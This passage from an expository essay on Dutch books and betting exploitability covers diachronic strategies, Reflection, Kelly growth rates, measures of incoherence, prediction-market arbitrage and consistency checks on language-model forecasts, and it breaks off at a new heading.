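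For the manager, the difference between the two tests is small in practice. He has no reason to give crash tickets away, and Catonini and Lanzani assume that an agent turns down any bet from which it expects no gain. If the manager behaves like this, the bettor has to pay him something, perhaps 0.001 per ticket. The bet then no longer counts as one that can lose and cannot win, but on 10,000 tickets the fund stands to win 10 or lose 9,990.

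### The manager and the treasurer

The converse theorem protects an agent that uses one set of prices. Suppose the fund also employs a treasurer, who agrees with the manager that a crash has probability 0.10. She has a fixed salary and tries to do what is best for the fund, so she values a no-crash ticket at 0.90. The bettor sells the manager a no-crash ticket for 0.99 and buys one from the treasurer for 0.91.

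Both are satisfied with their trades. The manager's pay rises by 0.002 (his 20 per cent share of a 0.01 gain) if there is no crash, and otherwise stays the same. The treasurer has sold for 0.91 a ticket that she expects to cost the fund 0.90. But the payouts on the two tickets cancel, so the fund, which paid 0.99 and received 0.91, has lost 0.08 whatever the market does.

Economists call a riskless profit from a difference in prices *arbitrage*. The bettor no longer needs the manager's credence to be accurate, and he doesn't need his own opinion about crashes. He only has to find two people who will trade the same bet at different prices.

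The philosopher David Christensen described a similar arrangement in 1991, the *double-agent Dutch book*. A bettor makes a sure profit by placing simultaneous bets with two people whose credences differ. Miller explains in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (2022) that if the two people share their finances, they both face a sure loss. One of Christensen's examples is a married couple in which the wife is more pessimistic about the weather. If she puts the probability of rain at 0.7 and he puts it at 0.5, the bettor can sell her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for 0.69 and buy the same ticket from him for 0.51. Their joint account then loses 0.18 whether or not it rains.

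Christensen used the couple to argue that a sure loss isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality, since two reasonable people can disagree about rain. The manager and the treasurer, by contrast, would give the same answer if asked how likely a crash was, so the problem would show only in their prices. They could protect the fund by trading with each other first. If she sold him the ticket at 0.95, both would think it a good deal and the fund would lose nothing.

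### When evidence arrives between the bets

A single agent can also use two sets of prices if it changes them over time, as it must when it learns something. The standard rule for changing them safely is *conditionalization*: after learning E and nothing more, the agent's new credence in A should be its old credence in A given E.

David Lewis devised a Dutch strategy against agents who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose an investor's credences are those in the middle column of the table above, so that she gives a crash a probability of 0.40 on the supposition of a recession. But she is slow to react to news. She plans to price a crash ticket at only 0.25 if she learns that a recession has begun. Before she knows, the bettor sells her three things:

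- for 0.08, a ticket that pays 1 if there is a recession and a crash;
- for 0.32, a ticket that pays 0.40 if there is no recession;
- for 0.03, a ticket that pays 0.15 if there is a recession.

Each price is fair by her credences, and she pays 0.43 in all. If there is no recession, she collects 0.40 and loses 0.03. If there is a recession, she collects 0.15 on the third ticket, and the first becomes an ordinary crash ticket, which the bettor buys back at her new price of 0.25. She again receives 0.40 in total and loses 0.03.

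The first two tickets together amount to a crash ticket bought for 0.40 and refunded if no recession comes. If a recession comes, she resells it for 0.25 and loses 0.15. The third ticket spreads that loss over both cases. If she planned to overreact, with a new price above 0.40, the bettor would reverse all the bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms later proved a converse, that an agent that follows the rule is safe from Dutch strategies of this kind.

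The manager is therefore also safe, as long as his contract stays the same. When he learns of a recession, he prices tickets by his credence given a recession and no crash, as the rule requires when applied to his distorted distribution. The rule gives no prices after a crash, because that distribution gives a crash a probability of 0. His pay is fixed after a crash, and he might accept any bet. But those bets can lose the fund money only if there is a crash, so the bettor still has no guaranteed profit.

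Lewis's strategy is less general than it looks. Van Fraassen pointed out that the bettor has to know in advance how the investor will depart from the rule. If she has no plan and simply ends up at 0.25, he cannot have known which side of the first three bets to take. (If she is only likely to follow a plan, he can sometimes insure himself with a side bet on whether she does.)

The things she might learn must also exclude one another. According to the encyclopedia, J. Dmitri Gallow showed that otherwise the rule itself can lead to a sure loss. Suppose a friend looks at a die and truthfully says either "at most 4" or "at least 3". Before he speaks, a ticket on "3 or 4" is worth 1/3. Someone who conditions on the remark being true will price the ticket at 1/2 whichever remark he makes. The bettor buys the ticket from her for 1/3 beforehand, sells it back for 1/2 afterwards, and makes a certain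 profit of 1/6. Her mistake is to condition on the die showing at most 4, for example, instead of on the friend having *said* so. If he chooses at random whenever both remarks are true, the ticket is still worth 1/3 after he has spoken.

### Updating with the wrong model

To condition on the friend's remark, a person needs a model of how the friend chooses what to say. Catonini and Lanzani prove that if an agent follows Bayes' rule, mistakes about how likely the evidence is in each state do not by themselves expose it to a sure loss. The agent's credence before the evidence arrives is still a weighted average of the credences it might have afterwards, so the bettor can't count on its price moving in one direction. He can still guarantee an expected profit in every state, as with the Monty Hall contestant.

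Suppose an economist gives a recession a probability of 1/2 and watches an indicator that she thinks is right nine times in ten but is actually right six times in ten. If it signals a recession, her credence rises to 0.9, and the bettor sells her a recession ticket for 0.85. If it signals no recession, her credence falls to 0.1, and he buys one from her for 0.15. She expects to gain 0.05 on either trade.

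If a recession is in fact coming, the indicator says so with probability 0.6, and she gains 0.15. Otherwise she has sold the ticket and loses 0.85. On average she loses

0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25.

If no recession is coming, the calculation is the same with the signals reversed, and she again loses 0.25 on average.

People make this kind of mistake when they read the same story in two newspapers and count it as two pieces of evidence, although both papers copied it from one agency. Catonini and Lanzani include such neglected correlations among their applications. The fund manager is in a similar position if the news is connected with crashes, because he reads it as if no crash were coming. The bettor doesn't need to know the true model exactly if the agent's error is large enough compared with the bettor's own.

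The result has an exception. If the agent still thinks a state is possible after seeing evidence that could never occur in that state, the bettor can sell the agent tickets that pay only if the state is the true one. Those tickets can't pay out, so the agent is certain to lose whenever that evidence turns up.

### Expecting to be distorted later

Some agents know in advance that their credences will go wrong. In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*, which says that an agent's current credence in an event, on the supposition that it will later have credence r in that event, should be r. Its current credence should therefore equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Van Fraassen argued that an agent that breaks this principle is open to a Dutch strategy.

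*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) gives the example of someone whose credence in heads is 0.5. She knows that she will find out if the coin lands heads, and that her credence will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Today the bettor buys from her a heads ticket for 0.50 and half a tails ticket for 0.25. Tomorrow he sells the heads ticket back at her new price. If the coin landed heads, he gets 1 for it. If it landed tails, he gets 0.50 for it, and the half ticket pays another 0.50. Either way he spends 0.75 and receives 1, so he makes 0.25, which is the difference between her current credence and her expected later one.

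She could avoid the loss by noticing her own price. If she sees herself quoting 0.50 tomorrow, she can work out that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst distinguish an agent that is unsure of its own credences, and so can learn from its prices, from one that knows its credences but is disposed to change its view of what is possible. Only the second kind faces a sure loss in every version of the betting setup they consider. They also count a loss as sure only if the agent could have foreseen it. A bettor who knew that a surgeon was about to tamper with someone's brain could profit for certain, but only because the victim lacked that information.

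According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find Reflection implausible despite the threat of a sure loss. In Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who has just swallowed it should not become 99 per cent confident now. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that in a year she will have forgotten the meal. She will then give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten spaghetti that night, because she eats it about one night in ten. She should still be confident now that she is eating spaghetti.

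Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replaces the principle with one that allows for the expected error:

credence in A now, supposing a later credence of r = r − D,

where D is the average amount by which r would exceed the credence that the later evidence supports. If the agent is certain that it will learn only truths and update correctly on them, D is zero and Reflection holds. If the later credence has no bearing on the event, as with the drug, the formula leaves the present credence where it was.

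In one of Briggs's examples, a magician called Persi is 90 per cent likely to know how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that his listener will believe him completely. If he says heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but the listener will have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05. Supposing she will later be certain of heads, her credence in heads now should be 0.95. A bettor can still use a Dutch strategy against her. He buys a heads ticket from her for 0.95, to be refunded if she doesn't become certain of heads. If she does, he sells it back to her for 1. He also sells her a ticket for 0.025 that pays 0.05 if she becomes certain of heads. She loses 0.025 whatever Persi says.

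The same arithmetic applies to prices as to credences. Suppose the manager starts the year on a contract that makes him bear a share of every loss, so he prices a no-crash ticket at 0.90. He knows that the bonus contract will start in July, when he would price the ticket at 1. Here D is 0.10. Even supposing that later price, he should still price the ticket at 0.90 in January, because a new contract is no evidence about the market. The bettor can buy the ticket from him at 0.91 in January and sell it back at 0.99 in July. The manager would avoid this loss if he followed Reflection and priced the ticket at 1 in January, but he would then start making the bad bets six months early.

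Briggs argues that the slow investor and Persi's listener have different faults, although both lose for certain. The test is to hold the bets fixed and ask whether they would also lose in worlds where the agent's beliefs were different. The investor's bets would, given that she can't be mistaken about what she has learned, but the listener's might not. If Persi says tails, the listener has made only the first two bets and has lost 0.025. In a world where she became certain of heads and the coin landed tails, those two bets would have gained her 0.975. Briggs calls the investor incoherent and the listener only self-doubting, because the listener correctly suspects that she will update badly. Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) objects that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

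### A change of contract

The manager's contract could also change in the other direction. Suppose the bets are on whether the market will crash in the autumn, and he is on the bonus contract until the end of June. From July he will bear 20 per cent of the fund's gains and losses whether or not the market crashes, so he will act on his credence of 0.10 in a crash. In June the bettor sells him a no-crash ticket for 0.99. In July, with no news about the market, the bettor buys it back for 0.91, so the fund is certain to lose 0.08. The July manager plays the same role as the treasurer. Miller notes that any Dutch strategy can be turned into a double-agent Dutch book by replacing the later agent with a second agent who acts at the same time as the first.

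The manager knows the date on his new contract, so he might anticipate this. Whether anticipating it saves the fund depends on which contract covers the June ticket.

If the new contract applies to everything the fund holds in July, he will refuse to buy, because the ticket costs 0.99, he values it at 0.90, and he will bear his share of the difference. But in that case his acting probability for an autumn crash was already 0.10 in June, because the old contract would not have protected him from one.

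Suppose instead that he is paid for each trade under the contract in force when he makes it. The June purchase then adds 0.002 to his pay without a crash and nothing with one. The July sale takes away 0.018 without a crash and adds 0.182 with one. By his own credence, the two trades together are worth

0.90 × (0.002 − 0.018) + 0.10 × 0.182 = 0.0038

to him. He can foresee every step of the plan and will still go along with it, since the fund bears the sure loss and he expects to gain.

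Foresight seems more useful to an agent that will count the result as a loss by its own standards. Suppose the indifferent agent with the shutdown button has a credence of 0.10 that someone will press the button next week. Tonight its programmers will replace its adjusted utility function with one that simply counts paperclips. A ticket pays 100 paperclips if nobody presses the button. The agent will pay 99 paperclips for a ticket today and sell it for 91 tomorrow.

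If the bettor will make tomorrow's offer only to an agent that already holds a ticket, the agent can protect itself by looking ahead. It sees that buying today leads to a loss of 8 even if nobody presses the button, so it declines. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued similarly that Dutch strategies are ineffective in general, because an agent will foresee them and avoid the first bets. Briggs finds a 1993 reply by Skyrms compelling.

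In this case the bettor can easily get around the defence by announcing that he will buy a ticket for 91 tomorrow whatever the agent does today. Tomorrow's agent will accept even if it has no ticket to hand over, because by then it expects to pay out only 90 on average. Today's agent therefore faces these results, in paperclips.

| Choice today | No press | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket for 99 | −8 | −8 |
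| Refuse | −9 | +91 |

Only the no-press column affects the agent's choice, and in that column buying loses 8 while refusing loses 9. So the agent buys, knowing that it will lose 8 whatever happens. By its own credence, refusing would have gained it 1 on average. Demski's bettor used the same method against the agent in Damascus.

The agent could defeat this plan if it could bind itself today not to sell tomorrow. It would then buy the ticket and keep it, because doing so is worth +1 in the no-press column, and the bettor would no longer have a guaranteed profit. But by the agent's own credence, the ticket it bought for 99 is worth 90, so it would have replaced a certain loss of 8 with an expected loss of 9.

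## Measuring how much a bettor can win

The agent with the paperclip ticket faced either a certain loss of 8 or an expected loss of 9. A bettor who could repeat the deal many times would prefer to win 9 on average, and one with a small reserve might prefer the certain 8. The right measure of how exploitable an agent is therefore depends on whether the bettor needs a guarantee. It also depends on whether the agent bets a fixed amount or a share of its wealth.

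### Expected loss per ticket

The simplest measure is the gap between the price of a ticket and the agent's credence. If the fund manager pays 0.99 for a no-crash ticket that is worth 0.90 by his own credence, the fund loses 0.09 on average. An agent with credence p in an event and acting probability q will buy tickets on it at any price up to q and sell them at any price down to q. So, by the agent's own credence, a bettor can expect to win at most the difference between p and q per ticket.

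The bettor can also choose which event to bet on. The manager prices a recession ticket at 0.133 when it is worth 0.20, a gap of 0.067. The gap on a crash ticket is 0.10, and no ticket has a larger gap. The manager acts as if a crash could not happen, which in effect takes the 0.10 of probability that belongs to a crash and spreads it over the other states, so no event's probability can rise or fall by more than 0.10.

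By this measure, the distortion in the agent with the shutdown button is small. Its credence in a press was 0.01, so it can lose at most 0.01 per ticket. But a small distortion can lead to a large total loss when an agent will accept any number of tickets. The sealed paperclip bet amounted to selling 1,000,001 tickets on a press at once, so the agent lost about 9,999 on average.

The gap is the right measure when the size of the bets is fixed and the agent can afford to lose them. It doesn't show how long the bettor will have to wait for a win. If he buys one crash ticket a year from the manager at 0.01, he loses money every year until the first crash, and he has about a 10 per cent chance of still waiting after 22 years.

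### Loss of wealth over repeated bets

Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin with all its wealth, again and again. Heads tickets and tails tickets both cost 0.50. The agent acts as if heads had probability 0.6, so it spends 60 per cent of its wealth on heads tickets and 40 per cent on tails tickets. Heads multiplies its wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 50 heads and 50 tails, in any order, it has

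(1.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰ = 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

of what it started with.

The expected loss on these bets is zero, because every ticket costs what it is worth. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the agent's average wealth after 100 tosses equals its starting wealth. But a few lucky runs account for most of that average. The agent finishes ahead only if at least 56 tosses land heads, which has a probability of about 14 per cent.

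The general formula comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which studies a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, let α(s) be the amount that a £1 bet on s returns, and let a(s) be the share of his wealth that he puts on s. Each time s happens, his wealth is multiplied by a(s)α(s). In the long run s happens in a fraction p(s) of the rounds, so the logarithm of his wealth grows per round by

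G = the sum of p(s) × log(a(s)α(s)) over all states s.

At fair odds, α(s) = 1/p(s). An agent that divides its wealth according to its acting probabilities sets a(s) = q(s), which gives

G = the sum of p(s) × log(q(s)/p(s)) = −D,

where D is the sum of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)). Statisticians call D the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so at fair odds any distortion makes the agent's wealth shrink. For the coin, using natural logarithms,

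D = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

The agent loses about 2 per cent of its wealth per toss and half of it every 34 tosses.

An agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible has a reason to divide it this way. Kelly shows that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the best shares are a(s) = p(s) whatever the odds. An agent with distorted probabilities will use q(s) instead of p(s). Its wealth may still grow if the odds favour it, but its growth rate is lower than an undistorted agent's by exactly D, because α(s) cancels when we subtract one rate from the other.

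Acting probabilities near zero affect growth much more than they affect the gap. If a crash has a probability of 0.10 each year and an agent spreads all its wealth over crash and no-crash tickets at fair prices, the two measures compare as follows.

| Acting probability of a crash | Largest gap per ticket | Long-run loss of wealth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 13% |
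| 0.001 | 0.099 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.10 | ruin |

An agent that acts as if a crash has zero probability bets nothing on one, so it loses all its wealth in the first crash. (In the formula, log(0.10/0) is infinite.) Until then its wealth grows by a ninth every year, so after five years without a crash it is up by 69 per cent.

All of this assumes that the agent reinvests what it wins. Kelly contrasts his gambler with one whose wife lets him bet only a dollar a week. That man should maximise his expected winnings, and the gap per ticket is the right measure of his mistakes. The growth measure also doesn't suit an agent that reinvests but cares only about its average wealth, because such an agent would stake everything on one outcome each time. Suppose its probabilities are accurate, its tips are right 60 per cent of the time, and it bets everything at even odds. After ten bets its average wealth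 is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times its starting wealth, but the chance that it has any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

### Guaranteed loss per unit staked

Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the agent both tickets receives 1.20 and pays out 1 whatever happens, so he gains 0.20. If he sells ten of each, he gains 2, although the agent's prices are the same. To measure the prices rather than the size of the bets, *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the agent's guaranteed loss by the amount one side must put up in advance to cover its bets. The highest ratio a bettor can reach is the agent's *rate of incoherence*.

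There are several reasonable amounts by which to divide the bettor's guaranteed profit of 0.20. The agent above can lose at most 0.60 on each ticket, so it puts up 1.20 and loses a sixth of that. The bettor can lose at most 0.40 on each, so he puts up 0.80 and earns 25 per cent. *Measures of incoherence* (2002), by the same three authors, also divides by the number of tickets, here two, which gives 0.10 per unit staked. The bettor does best by selling equal numbers of the two tickets. If he sells at least one and a half times as many of one as of the other, his profit is no longer guaranteed.

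With more events, the bettor can sometimes earn a higher return by leaving some out. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and an agent will pay 0.50 for a ticket on each that pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor sells all three for 1.50, pays out 1 and puts up 0.50 of his own money per ticket, so he earns a third of the 1.50 he put up. If the agent's prices were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20, selling all three would again earn a third. But *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999) shows that the bettor should then ignore the third event. He sells the first two tickets for 1.30, pays out at most 1 and puts up only 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, so he earns at least 3/7, or 43 per cent.

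An incoherent agent can price a new ticket without raising the bettor's rate of profit. Suppose its prices for the three events are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8, and it must then price a ticket on the second event that the seller will refund if the first one happens. Any price between 1/3 and 2/3 is safe, whereas a coherent agent would have exactly one safe price. The usual formula for conditional probability always gives a price within the safe range, in this case 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

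Schervish and colleagues apply the measure to ordinary statistical practice. A statistician must decide from one measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and she loses 1 if she is wrong. She always chooses a test that rejects 0 in 5 per cent of the cases where the quantity is 0. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, that test is best for someone who starts with a probability of about 0.76 that the quantity is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who starts with a probability of about 0.67. The precision of an instrument is no evidence about the quantity, so she is in effect quoting two prices for the same ticket. A bettor could guarantee himself up to 8.3 per cent of the amount she puts up.

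The rate of incoherence measures a profit that the bettor can calculate without knowing an agent's acting probabilities or its credences. For example, the bettor's trades with the fund manager and the treasurer made him 0.04 per ticket. The rate doesn't measure the distance between an agent's acting probabilities and its credences. The manager's rate is zero because his prices are coherent, however far his acting probabilities are from his credences.

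### What limits the bettor

In practice, a bettor wins less than these measures suggest. The agent can only lose what it has. If the fund holds 100, it can sell at most 101 crash tickets for a total of 1 and still pay out after a crash. Some agents also stop on their own, as the homeowner would after buying enough cover, but the manager has no such stopping point.

How much a bettor can win also depends on his reserves. If he pays 1 a year for 101 crash tickets and has only 10 to spend, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that he will run out of money before the first crash. Even a bet with a guaranteed profit ties up capital. A set of tickets that costs 0.98 and pays 1 in a year earns about 2 per cent, which may be less than a savings account would pay.

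The bettor also needs accurate enough credences to profit from bets that win only on average. A Dutch book doesn't require this, but he has to be sure that its bets refer to the same event. Two contracts on "a recession" may define it differently, and then he can lose both.

Finally, the agent can stop taking the bets. Someone who loses money on most purchases will soon notice. The fund's owner gets less warning, because the manager's bets look profitable every year until they ruin the fund.

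Competition between bettors can also protect the agent. If two bettors want the manager's crash tickets, they will bid the price up from 0.01 towards 0.10, and the fund will receive most of what its tickets are worth. Kelly notes a similar effect at the racetrack, where people bet repeatedly on a horse if its odds are too generous, and the extra bets shorten the odds.

### When markets drive out mistaken traders

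In the simplest case, markets get rid of agents who keep losing because their probabilities are wrong. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet all of it on every toss of a fair coin. One assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6, and each divides their wealth between heads and tails in line with those probabilities. If they trade only with each other, a ticket that pays 1 on heads must initially cost 0.55, the share of their total wealth that they bet on heads. Whatever the price, the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 after heads and 0.4/0.5 after tails. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mistaken trader has only 13 per cent as much wealth as the accurate one, and the price has fallen to about 0.51.

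Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, prove a much more general result for *complete* markets, in which people can trade tickets on every possible event. Whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on her beliefs and her discount factor (how much she values future spending compared with present spending), not on her attitude to risk. All else equal, the market favours traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth.

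The "all else equal" condition matters a great deal. Suppose the accurate trader spends 4 per cent of her wealth after every toss and the mistaken one spends only 1 per cent. His beliefs lower his growth rate relative to hers by about 0.020 per toss, but his lower spending raises it by log(0.99/0.96), or about 0.031, so he ends up with nearly all the money.

Markets are also rarely complete. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, a trader's utility function can affect her survival, and the hypothesis that markets select for accurate beliefs fails. For example, if traders can buy only one asset, they can't bet against each other's opinions, and their wealth depends on how much they save. A trader who overestimates the asset's return may save more because of it, and so outlast someone who estimates it correctly. Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 paper on whether markets favour people who predict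 accurately gives conditions that a trader must meet to survive, but Blume and Easley later show that meeting them is not enough.

The reason a trader's acting probabilities are distorted also matters. The farmer prices a dry summer at 2/3 because she needs money then, and she spends her winnings when the dry summer comes. Her distortion therefore doesn't compound from year to year or drive her out of the market, whereas a trader who believed the probability was 2/3 would keep reinvesting on that basis and eventually vanish from the market. The manager's fund also disappears from the market, but he keeps the pay he has already received and can start again if he finds new investors.

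### People who judge each bet separately

The clearest experimental evidence of people accepting bad combinations of bets comes from Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. They asked people to make two choices, both of which would count:

- a sure gain of £2.40 (A), or a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10 (B);
- a sure loss of £7.50 (C), or a 75 per cent chance of losing £10 (D).

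Many people like the safe gain in A and would rather take the gamble in D than accept the loss in C. But A and D together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give the same chances of gaining £2.50 and losing £7.50, which is 10p better either way.

We can treat the second choice as a decision about whether to buy a ticket. Starting from a loss of £10, someone who takes C gets £2.50 back for certain, while someone who takes D gives up that £2.50 for a 25 per cent chance of getting the £10 back. So a person who chooses A and D sells one 25 per cent chance of £10 for £2.40 and buys another for £2.50. Separate draws decide the two gambles, so she won't necessarily end up 10p worse off, but her overall chances are worse than they could have been.

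Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Of the 53 who made the two choices for real money, 28 per cent chose A and D. When the experimenters offered another 45 people the four combinations directly, nobody chose A and D. When people made the two choices with hypothetical stakes a hundred times larger, 54 per cent chose A and D. In a survey of the American public that included the same problem, also with hypothetical stakes, 66 per cent chose the bad pair when they saw two separate choices, and 6 per cent when they saw the combinations. In another of the survey's problems, 29 per cent chose the bad pair even when they saw the combinations, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

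They also prove that the problem is general. For anyone who judges bets one at a time, some pair of independent bets will lead her to a bad combination, unless adding a fixed sum to every prize leaves her attitude to the risk unchanged.

This is evidence that the participants' choices were inconsistent with each other, but not that their beliefs were mistaken, because the experimenters told everyone the chances. The participants also had no unusual reason to value money more in one outcome than in another. A bettor could take just 10p from each of them, and only if he could stop them from adding up the two choices.

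### Overpriced longshots

At racetracks, bets on unlikely winners return less on average than bets on favourites. Economists call this the *favourite–longshot bias*. Bettors may mistakenly believe that longshots win more often than they do. Or they may know the chances and accept a lower average return because they enjoy the small chance of a large prize. In that case, their acting probability for the longshot would be higher than their credence. In work published in 2010, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers treated the choice between these explanations as the central question about the bias.

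Prices on single horses can't show whether bettors overestimate small chances or simply like long odds, because both explanations predict that longshots will be expensive. Compound bets may help. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 costs 12p if it has a one in ten chance of winning, and 2p if it has a one in a hundred chance. Another ticket pays £1 only if two independent one-in-ten events both happen. A bettor who overestimates each chance should pay about 0.12 × 12p, or 1.4p, for this ticket, while one who knows that the overall chance is one in a hundred and simply likes long odds should pay 2p.

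The bias may have other causes. *A Method for Winning at Lotteries* (2018) lists seven proposed explanations, including bettors with inside information and limits on arbitrage. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) argues that the bias can arise without any error in reasoning, because it keeps bets fair when people's probability estimates are noisy. This might happen if, for example, a bookmaker's estimates for horses that win one race in fifty were equally often 0.01 and 0.03. If he offered odds that matched his estimates, a winning £1 bet would return £100 or about £33, an average of £67, when the fair return is £50. He would have to shorten the odds on longshots to break even.

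Researchers can follow individual accounts in prediction markets, where people trade tickets on elections, sports and other events. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of the large online market Polymarket, points out that misperception, one of the two main explanations for the bias, is a claim about how prices compare with outcomes. The other explanation, love of risk, is a claim about who buys the extreme tickets and what they earn, so the study also examines which accounts repeatedly buy very cheap and very expensive tickets.

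*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that longshots in these markets are slightly overpriced well before the day being forecast, but that this error fades as forecasts improve. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the bias reverses, and favourites become much more overpriced. Betting against an overpriced favourite costs little, so one win can cover several losses, whereas betting against a longshot wins often but leaves little profit after fees. The paper suggests that traders may become overconfident, and so hold mistaken beliefs, once few outcomes remain. But its evidence is a mismatch between prices and results, which traders with accurate beliefs could also produce if they liked backing near-certain winners.

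### Arbitrage on a prediction market

Polymarket also provides the largest measured case of incoherent prices. On each question it sells a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket, one of which will pay $1. A trader who can buy both for less than $1 in total is guaranteed a profit. So is one who can buy a "yes" ticket on every candidate in an election for less than $1 in total.

Saguillo and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 17,218 yes-or-no questions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. In 7,051 of them, the "yes" and "no" prices at some point added up to far enough below $1 to pass the study's threshold for arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues estimate from records of 86 million orders that traders made about $39.6 million by exploiting inconsistent prices. About $10.6 million of this came from trading "yes" and "no" on a single question, and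 most of the rest from buying tickets across all the outcomes of one event. The most successful account made just over $2 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

Arbitrage between separate markets was much less profitable. A market on who will win an election constrains another on the margin of victory, but someone has to notice the connection. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections. The model classed 1,576 pairs as dependent, but after an automatic check and a manual one, only 13 remained as arbitrage opportunities. Traders had made about $95,000 from them.

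These profits carried more risk than a theoretical Dutch book because a trader has to buy the tickets one after another, and the price of the second can change after he has bought the first. The study counts purchases within about an hour of each other as one arbitrage, so its total may include some trades in which the buyer took a real risk and was lucky.

The study shows that the market's prices were incoherent, but not that any trader had mistaken beliefs or bet against their own beliefs. Like Christensen's married couple, two traders can each be coherent and still disagree enough to give an arbitrageur a sure profit.

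### Language models as forecasters

Language models can produce probability forecasts on demand, and researchers can check those forecasts for consistency long before anyone knows the results. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models related questions in separate queries. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. In one of their ten checks, they asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 1. In another, they asked the same question in different words. In others, they tested whether the models' conditional probabilities fit their unconditional ones.

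The study measures an inconsistency by the profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee himself from it. The arbitrageur trades with an imaginary market maker that starts from the model's forecasts. If he moves the probability of an event from r to r′, he receives log(r′/r) if it happens and log((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. The arbitrageur moves these to x and 1 − x, and chooses x so that he gains the same amount either way. His guaranteed profit is then

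−2 × log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, which the study uses as its threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057. Like the growth rate, this measure uses logarithms, so it penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of its time, often failed. On questions from forecasting sites, it exceeded the threshold for 58 per cent of the pairs of opposites, 56 per cent of the paraphrases, and 27 per cent of the cases where one event implied another. These results are for 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of systems in use in 2026.

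Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. On the forecasting-site questions, the correlation between a model's arbitrage score and its forecasting error was 0.62 across all ten checks, and 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities. The researchers also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A model could also pass several of the checks by answering 50 per cent to every question, though its forecasts would be useless.

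The study shows that the models' forecasts are incoherent, though some of this may be random variation between queries rather than a settled disagreement between two beliefs. The models never placed a bet. The researchers calculated the arbitrage from the forecasts, so the study does not show that the models act on distorted probabilities. Paleka and colleagues suggest studying inconsistent decisions in later work. An experimenter looking for an agent like the manager would have to ask a model for its forecast and then offer it tickets on the same event, with stakes that its instructions give it a reason to care about. If the model predicted rain with probability 0.3 but paid 0.5 for a rain ticket, its forecasts could pass all ten checks and a bettor who sold it tickets could still expect to make 0.2 on each one.

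## Deciding whether exploitability is a fault

A bettor who makes 0.2 on every ticket he sells to an agent knows that the agent is profitable, but not whether it has made a mistake. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for sure losses. Many of them wanted to defend *probabilism*, the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability, and the Dutch book theorem seemed to give them an argument for it. Hájek sets it out in four steps:

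- An agent's credences match its betting prices.
- If its prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.
- If there is such a set, the agent is open to a sure loss.
- An agent that is open to a sure loss is irrational.

The second step is the theorem. Philosophers dispute the other three, and even those who accept the conclusion disagree about why the loss matters.

### The loss as a cost

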